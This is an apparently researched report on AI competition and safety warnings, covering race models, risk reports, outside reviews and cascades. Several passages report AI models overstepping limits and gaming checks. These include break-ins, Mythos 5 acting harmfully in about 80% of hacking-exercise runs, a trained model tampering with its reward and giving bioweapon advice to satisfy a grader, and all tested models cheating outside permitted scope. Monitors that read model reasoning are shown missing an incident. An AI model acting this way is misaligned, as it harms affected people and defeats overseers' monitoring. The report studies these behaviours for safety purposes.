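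Solving Kocourek's equations for fairly difficult research shows the size of these effects when the prize and the cost parameter are 1 and the discount rate is 0.2. A firm's effort is the rate at which it makes breakthroughs. A firm with no breakthroughs has an effort of 0.34 if its rival has none either, but only 0.24 if its rival has one. A firm with one breakthrough raises its effort from 0.53 to 0.72 when its rival makes one too.

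A firm in this model therefore wants to announce a breakthrough only if it expects its rival to stay behind for some time. Firms announce immediately when research is difficult enough. When research is easy, they never announce, because the rival will soon catch up and the news will then make the rival work harder. The easy case seems closer to AI, where developers often match each other's capabilities within months. It also fits Ding's assumption that a leader has reason to fear pursuit.

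In Gill (2004), *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a leader may publish early results to show that it is committed to a project, hoping its rival will give up. But the rival can use whatever the leader publishes. When competition is fairly weak and development costs are moderate, the leader abandons the project if its results are poor, publishes them if they are promising, and keeps them secret if they are very good, unless the rival could learn very little from them. Gill and Ding agree that the strongest developers can be the most secretive, but Gill's leader is protecting its knowledge, whereas Ding's worries about how the rival will react to being behind.

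Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials to see how drug companies responded when a competitor announced an early-stage trial in the same area of medicine. They invested less if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. This is some evidence against the idea that leaders' warnings cause rivals to speed up, since a leader is by definition a strong competitor.

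AI companies may respond differently, however. A patent may block a drug firm that comes second, or doctors may have settled on the first treatment. An AI developer that is six months late can still sell its model, and several already do. A follower close behind the leader seems more likely to keep pursuing it than to give up. A follower with much less money and computing power might not be able to speed up, no matter what it learned.

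### Does openness make technology races more dangerous?

Ding models one warning and one response. Other researchers have asked whether a whole race is safer when the competitors know each other's capabilities, and their answers depend on how close the competitors are and whether they can slow down in response.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled two states racing to build a powerful weapon. Each state chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and a higher level slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that doing so doesn't end in disaster.

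Their results are simplest in the extreme case where the faster state always wins and both states know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a state minds losing, on a scale from 0 to 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap is only 0.09, the leader chooses 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%.

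Learning about a rival can therefore calm a race or make it more dangerous. States can be careful if they discover a wide gap, but they cut corners if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is riskier than secrecy only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that, unless the rivalry is very hostile, a state that is behind and not very capable doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

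During the Cold War, the United States sped up its work in response to both real and imagined Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States gave new priority to its own delayed programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. In the same period, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own, and by the time it learned in 1961 that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A developer that exaggerates its model's abilities in a safety warning could similarly cause a rival to rush to match abilities that don't exist.

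Revealing progress can help rivals slow down together, a benefit that Ding's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, each can prefer to keep pace with safety research as long as the other does. This restraint is harder to maintain when a firm can hide its internal models. Suppose safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed, and a firm can conceal its progress for six months. It could race during that time and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed.

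A warning that a model is dangerous could support restraint by revealing hidden progress and by convincing the rival that the risk is high. But openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that can stop permanently but aren't sure that their rivals are rational enough to stop too. Each firm would prefer the other to stop first. If firms learn of a stop quickly, they lose less by waiting, so at moderate levels of trust a little more transparency can make them less willing to stop. Still more transparency makes them more willing again, because each firm can then expect its rival to notice a stop and follow almost at once.

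### Evidence of pursuit among AI companies

The best-documented case of an AI company reacting to news of a competitor's progress concerns mathematics. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, and began trying to solve the remaining ones the same day. On September 5, a group with about 10,000 AI agents working at once proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down.

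OpenAI had raced to match a result that its competitors didn't have. It later learned that the rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem but not Navier–Stokes.

The rumour may not have started the work, though. OpenAI also credited the strong performance of a new model it had been training since August 28. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster said that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its focus after learning of the pair's work. Either way, OpenAI seems to have redirected a large amount of computing power within days because of a rumour.

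Ding cites this episode as evidence that AI companies respond to signs of progress. It supports that claim well, but is much weaker evidence that safety warnings cause pursuit. The rumour contained no warning of danger, so OpenAI had no new reason to be careful. OpenAI also mostly used an AI model it was already training, whereas pursuit in Ding's model means bringing forward research that makes an accident more likely.

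An experiment with human players supports the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also took their opponent's previous choices into account. But players in a game don't have to answer to customers, regulators or safety staff. The finding also concerns a player's position in the race, not the effect of hearing a warning.

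The closest candidate for pursuit following an actual warning is OpenAI's expansion of its trusted-access programme after Anthropic's April announcement. It probably shouldn't count as pursuit under Ding's definition, because giving defenders more access to an existing model doesn't add the same risk of an accident as rushing to build a more capable one.

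## How reliable is a leader's judgement as a guide for followers?

A leader's judgement of its own models is useful evidence, but a follower should discount it. In autumn 2026, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They were much less sure that Anthropic would notice if the risk rose. A leader's judgement also depends on its own training and monitoring, which don't cover a follower's models. And a leader's warning may come too late for a follower that is only a few months behind.

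### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a 186-page report covering February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. If something did go wrong, the report argues, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

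METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

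Doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect high risk makes a "low" rating weaker evidence, even if the rating is correct. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. Anthropic's methods would give a "low" rating 90% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. A "low" rating should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but any method that often misses high risk will have the same problem.

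METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could find gaps in the argument but was unlikely to find facts Anthropic had left out. The company could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's feedback.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. On October 15, five days before the review came out, it announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the company cannot veto publication of their analysis.

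METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the report, on the danger that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the same danger. A follower that copied Anthropic's ratings would have missed both objections.

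Followers can't easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A leader's fear of helping competitors catch up can therefore weaken the warnings it does give. The redacted evidence might not have shown who was right anyway, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

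### What the tests can't measure

Many tests of dangerous capabilities have become too easy for the leaders' models. When a model solves nearly everything in a test, the score shows only the minimum it can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

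For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) depended even more on Anthropic. Its main evidence included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member, all of which Anthropic supplied. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. This is much better than no outside check, but a follower shouldn't treat Anthropic's verdict and METR's as independent.

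Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, in that developers can test only for failures they have thought of. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as serious as it found in the 2026 break-ins. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

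Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those designed to block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation and nobody was getting hurt.

An undiscovered incident can also mislead outside reviewers. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* considered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because it knew of no major incidents involving the model. But an early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for the January break-in, which Anthropic didn't discover until August. One incident with an early version might not have changed METR's conclusion, but METR should have been able to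 consider it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If so, a follower that copied a leader's tests would also get reassuring scores that were poor evidence of safety.

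### Which parts of a leader's case apply to a follower

Even a sound judgement about a leader's model may not hold for a follower's. Some steps in Anthropic's argument are much more likely than others to apply to a follower's model.

| Step in Anthropic's argument | Does it apply to a follower's model? |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Probably, if the follower's model is weaker at the relevant skills |
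| Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes hidden misalignment unlikely | No, the follower needs a record of its own |
| Anthropic's training is somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment | Only if the follower trains its models in a similar way and as carefully |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Only if the follower has comparable safeguards and users can't remove them |

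METR thought the first step mattered most, and it is also the step that followers can most easily borrow. That advantage will shrink as models improve and the other steps matter more.

Models of similar ability can behave very differently depending on their training. Anthropic made the deliberately flawed model for its simulations of the summer's break-ins by further training one of its larger models in 80 real training environments where it knew the model could cheat. (A training environment is a set of tasks with an automatic way of rewarding success.) Besides attacking simulated companies, this model tampered with its own reward system and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. It hadn't misbehaved to the same degree before the extra training.

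This experiment is relevant to followers because flawed environments are common. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Some flawed environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors. A follower that builds environments quickly and never checks them this way could train a model that is no more capable than the leader's but considerably more dangerous. However, Anthropic made the model in the experiment bad on purpose, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often.

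A judgement about one model doesn't reliably apply even to other models from the same company. In the exercise where Mythos 5 did severe harm about 80% of the time, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may exaggerate what they would do in reality. If two of Anthropic's own models can differ by 50 percentage points, its judgement of one is a poor guide to a model that another developer trained.

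The products that companies build around their models can also differ. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines what it calls "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. An agent with reassuring initial test results could behave differently after weeks of such additions, and a leader that gives its agents less freedom might never see the problem.

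Open weights make two of these differences worse. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, which happened because the models were being tested without filters. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters. A follower that releases open weights should therefore pay more attention to how a leader's model behaves in tests without filters than to how safe the finished product is.

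Hosted and downloadable models also differ in what a follower can do when a leader changes its mind. A follower that had relied on Anthropic's July view of its break-ins could respond to the September revision by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

A follower can also encounter a danger before any leader does, for example by training heavily on biological data or by giving its agents access that leaders consider too risky. The follower then has no leader's judgement to rely on, and the leaders' system cards would contain no warning about the danger.

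### Comparisons across developers

Tests that give several companies' models the same tasks could show a follower how far its models differ from a leader's. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has compared how often models cheat in hacking tests. The institute didn't prompt any model to cheat, and it counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions from start to finish, and the researchers checked the monitor against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. The monitor may have missed some cheating, so the researchers treat their results as lower bounds.

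All five models in the comparison cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

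These results suggest that cheating doesn't come from one company's training alone, so a follower would be unwise to assume that its own models don't cheat. UK AISI warns that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, because a capable model can find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. A follower with less capable models could therefore face a lower risk than a leader, at least for a while, even if its models cheat just as often.

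But the models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, but xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not. These two exercises mostly compare leaders with each other, although followers would learn most from such comparisons because they have the least evidence of their own.

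### How one mistake can spread to everyone

Followers that wait for one leader's verdict will all repeat its mistakes, but errors can spread even when every developer runs its own test. Economists call it an *information cascade* when people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others decided before them. Suppose ten developers have similar models, and each has a test with an 80% chance of correctly showing whether the models share some danger. They announce verdicts one after another, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. Before any testing, the danger is as likely to be present as absent.

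1. The first developer's test shows no danger, so it announces "safe".
2. The second developer's test also shows no danger, and it announces "safe". (If its test had disagreed with the first verdict, the evidence would have been evenly balanced. Assume that it would then have trusted its own test.)
3. The third developer's test shows danger. But it can infer that two equally good tests showed none, so the chance of danger is only 20%. It announces "safe".
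4. The fourth developer knows that the third would have announced "safe" whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from the third verdict. It is in the same position as the third and also announces "safe". So do the remaining six.

Eight of the ten tests have no effect on the outcome. If the danger is real, the first two developers both miss it 4% of the time, and then all ten miss it. Including cases where the early verdicts disagree and a cascade starts later, the group settles on the wrong answer about 6% of the time. If the developers had shared their test results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

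Real developers don't announce verdicts one after another, and they often share errors without copying each other, as when several of them buy tests from the same supplier. But the example shows why the evidence behind a verdict is more useful to other companies than the verdict alone. Anthropic's redactions removed this kind of evidence from METR's assessment. Cotra similarly complains that system cards and risk reports usually contain too little detail for a competitor to reproduce the safety work and see whether it succeeds on its own models, even though public documents are the main way that companies learn about each other's safety work.

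However, independent testing makes it more likely that at least one developer misses a real danger. With ten independent tests, the chance is 89%, compared with 20% if nine developers copy the first. If a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe, copying looks much safer. Independent tests then help only if the developers that find the danger warn the others and are taken seriously. When there is no danger, there is also an 89% chance that at least one developer raises a false alarm. The best response to a rival's alarm is therefore usually to test again, and to pause release if a mistake would be irreversible.

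### How much warning a follower gets

A warning is useful to a follower only if it comes early enough to act on. The time to spare is

*W* = *L* − *n* − *d* − *s*

where *L* is the follower's lag behind the leader, *n* is the time the leader takes to notice the danger, *d* is the time it takes to disclose it, and *s* is the time the follower needs to install safeguards. If *W* is negative, the follower's model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready.

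Anthropic's record in 2026 gives some realistic values for the leader's delay, *n* + *d*:

- **Hacking ability.** Anthropic was still training Claude Mythos Preview in February and announced what it could do on April 7, so the delay was about two months at most.
- **The April break-ins.** The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. It took about three months to find them and then six days to publish.
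- **The January break-in.** Anthropic took about seven months to find this one and published it in September, for a total of about eight months.

The time needed to install safeguards is harder to estimate. Anthropic's overhaul of its training environments took about a month. The company also began a wider effort to improve its security in early April, but most teams didn't meet their targets until early summer, even though it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The table uses an estimate of one month for a follower, which is probably optimistic for a smaller company.

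| Danger | Leader's delay | Time to spare with a 3-month lag | With a 6-month lag | With a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | About 2 months | 0 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| April break-ins | About 3 months | −1 month | 2 months | 8 months |
| January break-in | About 8 months | −6 months | −3 months | 3 months |

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders, and the gap differs between skills. A follower six months behind (an assumed round figure) would have had time to prepare for two of these dangers but would have run into the third about three months too early. If it needed three months for safeguards instead of one, it would have had one month to spare for the first danger and none for the second.

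Anthropic was faster to report the dangerous ability than the dangerous behaviour, presumably because it routinely tests for hacking skill but had no test for the behaviour. Followers can probably expect earlier warnings about what models can do than about how they misbehave.

The formula overestimates how much warning followers get about dangers that don't require a leading model. The main target in Irregular's tests was easy, so followers' models may have been capable of similar break-ins at the same time as Anthropic's, with an effective lag close to zero. A company that hosts its own model can still add safeguards after a late warning. Such a warning helps an open-weight developer much less, because earlier copies of its model remain in circulation.

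### When a borrowed judgement is better than a weak test

A follower's own tests may still be a less reliable guide than a leader's judgement. Anthropic could give METR a single model's scores on 212 benchmarks. A small company might run only a dozen, with less skill at getting a model to do its best, and mistake a poor score for evidence that the model is safe.

Suppose a leader's tests catch 90% of the dangers in its own model, and the leader's model shares 80% of the dangers in the follower's model. By relying on the leader, the follower would learn of 72% of the dangers in its own model. If the follower's own tests catch only half, it does better by relying on the leader. Its own tests would be better only if fewer than about 56% of the dangers were shared.

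A follower would do better still to use both its own tests and the leader's judgement. If the two developers' tests tend to miss different dangers, the follower catches 86% of the dangers in its model. If one model in five is dangerous and the tests never raise false alarms, a model that passes the follower's own tests still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. The chance is about 7% after an all-clear from the leader, and about 3% after both. The improvement would be smaller if the follower used the leader's tests, because it would miss many of the same dangers.

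A follower can also test its model more easily than a leader can, because tests that are too easy for the leaders' models may still be hard enough for its own. METR couldn't find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with 38 difficult tasks, but if a follower's model fails most of them despite a serious effort to make it succeed, the follower has found a limit. If leaders released the tests they no longer need, along with instructions for running them well, followers could rely partly on their own measurements instead of a leader's judgement.

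## Why might a follower disbelieve or ignore a sound warning?

A follower may dismiss a sound warning because it suspects that the sender wants customers or favourable laws. It may also believe the warning and carry on, because it would lose its position by slowing down alone and might make nobody safer. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive mocked Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview. By September, the heads of both companies were calling for slower development, but they wanted their competitors to slow down too.

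### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" while speaking to the podcaster Ashlee Vance. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people in the industry use safety concerns to justify keeping AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

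The joke is about Anthropic's motives. In the remarks Shopifreaks quotes, Altman didn't deny that the model could find serious software flaws. The $100 million may refer to the usage credits Anthropic had promised defenders. It was giving these away, though it might recover some of the cost from later sales.

OpenAI had been restricting access to its own hacking tools since February, so it evidently took the danger seriously even while its chief executive ridiculed a competitor's warning about it. A rival's public scorn is therefore poor evidence of what it believes, especially when it sells a competing product.

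### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often at the expense of smaller competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

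Clark called the criticism "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* connects the dispute to SB 53, a California law on AI transparency that no other major AI company had publicly supported. Clark replied that Anthropic backed a state law only because Congress had failed to act, and that simple rules with thresholds could protect startups.

Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) suggested that both sides might be hypocritical. Sacks and some of his colleagues came from wealthy technology circles, while Anthropic professed "appropriate fear" of AI and spent billions on advancing it. A follower could reasonably ask why a company that believes its own warnings about AI keeps building it.

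Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes his objection that models would have to wait for a new regulator's approval, which would put the United States at a disadvantage to China. (The DMV is the American agency that licenses drivers.) Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most capable models.

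By October, the argument had narrowed to which models a law should cover. Sacks wrote that some ideas in an Anthropic-drafted bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold many startups would eventually cross. He had a point, since the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code want the European Commission to reconsider the same threshold for a similar reason.

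Exemptions address a startup's objections well, but a close follower's less well. A company six months behind the leaders would probably be above any sensible threshold, and would have to comply with fewer staff than they have. It may still be suspicious of a well-drafted proposal, because it is also the competitor that a leader would most like to slow down.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a related objection to Amodei's September call for slower development. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but didn't want Amodei to set the pace.

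### What makes a warning harder to dismiss

Neither charge shows that a warning is false, because a company can profit from saying something true. A sender can still reduce suspicion by making a sacrifice, letting outsiders check its evidence, or giving rivals evidence they can reproduce.

A sacrifice is persuasive only if the developer has no other reason to make it. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but exclusivity can make a product more desirable. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain as marketing, because delayed training would not impress customers. According to Kahn, some of the training stopped for two weeks, and OpenAI attributed its new controls partly to an unreleased model, Astra, which it said posed "critical" cybersecurity risks. That rating might impress customers.

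Outside checks help to show that a danger is real, but they don't settle whether the sender's proposed remedy is fair. A follower can accept every fact in a warning and still oppose the law the sender wants. Outside checks are therefore more useful against the charge that a warning is marketing than against the charge that it is an attempt to gain favorable regulation.

Evidence is most useful when a rival can reproduce it, because the rival then doesn't have to trust anyone. For example, Anthropic didn't need to trust OpenAI's motives to search its own records after the July disclosure.

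| Warning in 2026 | Cost to the sender | Outside check | Can a rival reproduce the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April | Lost sales and free credits, which it might partly recover | Software maintainers examined and repaired flaws | It can examine repaired flaws, but not test the model without access |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July | Embarrassment, legal risk and delayed training | Hugging Face detected the break-in; METR and Redwood Research investigated | It can look for similar behaviour in its own records |
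| Amodei on swarms of agents, September | Little, unless governments act | Outsiders can assess only the reasoning | No |

The last warning in the table is Amodei's forecast that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Nobody can verify it before the date arrives, and by then the warning would be useless, so followers have to judge it by the reasoning behind it and the sender's record.

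### Two developers with private warning systems

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines why rivals might treat genuine warnings as manipulation. It models two competing developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each developer decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

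The first result is a "hysteresis trap", where hysteresis means a system's tendency to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. The developers set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce coordinated action. Real developers could fall into the same trap, since they mostly write their own capability thresholds and decide when a model has reached them.

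The second result is that a developer can undermine trust in shared evidence by selecting what it discloses to make a danger look more severe. For example, if a developer runs 20 tests of a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A rival that sees only the alarming result can't tell whether it was the only test or the worst of 20. Once the rival suspects selection, it will discount honest reports too.

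According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. Distant followers may find a warning harder to believe because they may lack a model capable of showing the danger. Close followers can check more easily, but they are also the most likely to respond by pursuing the leader.

### A game in which players knew the risk

Disbelief can't explain every ignored warning. Players of the online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* often chose the unsafe option even though the screen showed their own risk in every round.

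The researchers recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company in a technological race:

- **Progress.** Safe development moved a player forward by one step, and unsafe development by 1.5.
- **Earnings per round.** Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
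- **Length.** From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The expected length was nine rounds.
- **Prize.** The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players shared the prize.
- **Setback.** A player who won or tied could lose all the points from the game. The chance was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

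A single unsafe choice was tempting even with the 90% maximum. If two players choose safe in all nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice instead, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, which averages out to about 99 points.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

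The opponent's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do next. For a player who had just chosen safe and was in an average race position, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. After choosing unsafe themselves, players who were ahead tended to choose unsafe again more often than those who were behind. The researchers also hadn't planned these analyses beforehand.

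The experiment is reasonable evidence that people will take a known risk when a competitor has just done so. It can't show how much competition contributes to this risk-taking, because every player had a rival and unsafe development earned more points in every round. A player who wanted points and didn't care about the race would have had the same temptation.

The danger also differed from an AI catastrophe. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid it by being safe, whereas a careful company can't protect itself from a global disaster that a competitor causes. Companies could therefore be less willing than the players to hold back alone, though the shared danger also gives them a reason to seek an agreement.

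### When two firms can sustain a slower pace

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how companies can agree about a danger and still race. In the model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances steadily. Once the more capable firm moves ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on four quantities:

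- *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed.
- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own capability advances at top speed.
- *β* is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability does the same. It is smaller than *α*, so both firms gain when they advance together.
- *λ* is the rate at which disasters occur whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research.

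If both firms start level with safety research, they can sustain a pace that matches it only if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together instead of keeping to the pace of safety research. They can hold back only if the risk of disaster is at least as large as this gain.

The condition makes restraint possible but not certain, because racing is also an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its plan alone) unless *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Above that threshold, a leader does better to slow down at least briefly, even if its rival always races.

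Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, *α* is 40% a year and *β* is 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two limits work:

| Disaster rate when ahead of safety research | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| From 5% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing; a leader would no longer race regardless of its position |

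A convincing warning could raise both firms' estimate of the danger from 3% to 10% a year. Restraint would become possible, but each firm would still race if it expected the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make the leader race.

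These limits reflect only the firms' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier, because firms then lose less by waiting. If safety research moved at 80% of top speed in the example, the limits would fall from 5% and 20% to 2% and 8%.

Even in the model's cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. In the model, the follower's racing adds no danger because only the more capable AI system creates risk. In reality, a less capable system with weak safeguards can be more dangerous than the leader's, so this result doesn't justify a follower ignoring warnings.

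### Why hidden development makes restraint harder

To represent hidden internal models, Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. They show that joint racing is an equilibrium however long the delay, even if the danger is very high. When two equally advanced firms are racing, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other's model will still be just as far ahead of safety research.

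Pacing is more fragile. In the middle range of danger, it can last only if the delay before a rival notices cheating is no longer than a limit, *L*\*. At that limit, a firm would earn the same by pacing forever as by secretly racing until its rival noticed and began to race too. With a longer delay, a cheater could gain enough of a lead to make cheating worthwhile. Below the middle range, pacing can't last even if the delay is very short, and above it, pacing can last whatever the delay.

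The following limits come from solving the paper's equation with the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year:

| Disaster rate | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 6% a year | About 8 months |
| 7% a year | About 16 months |
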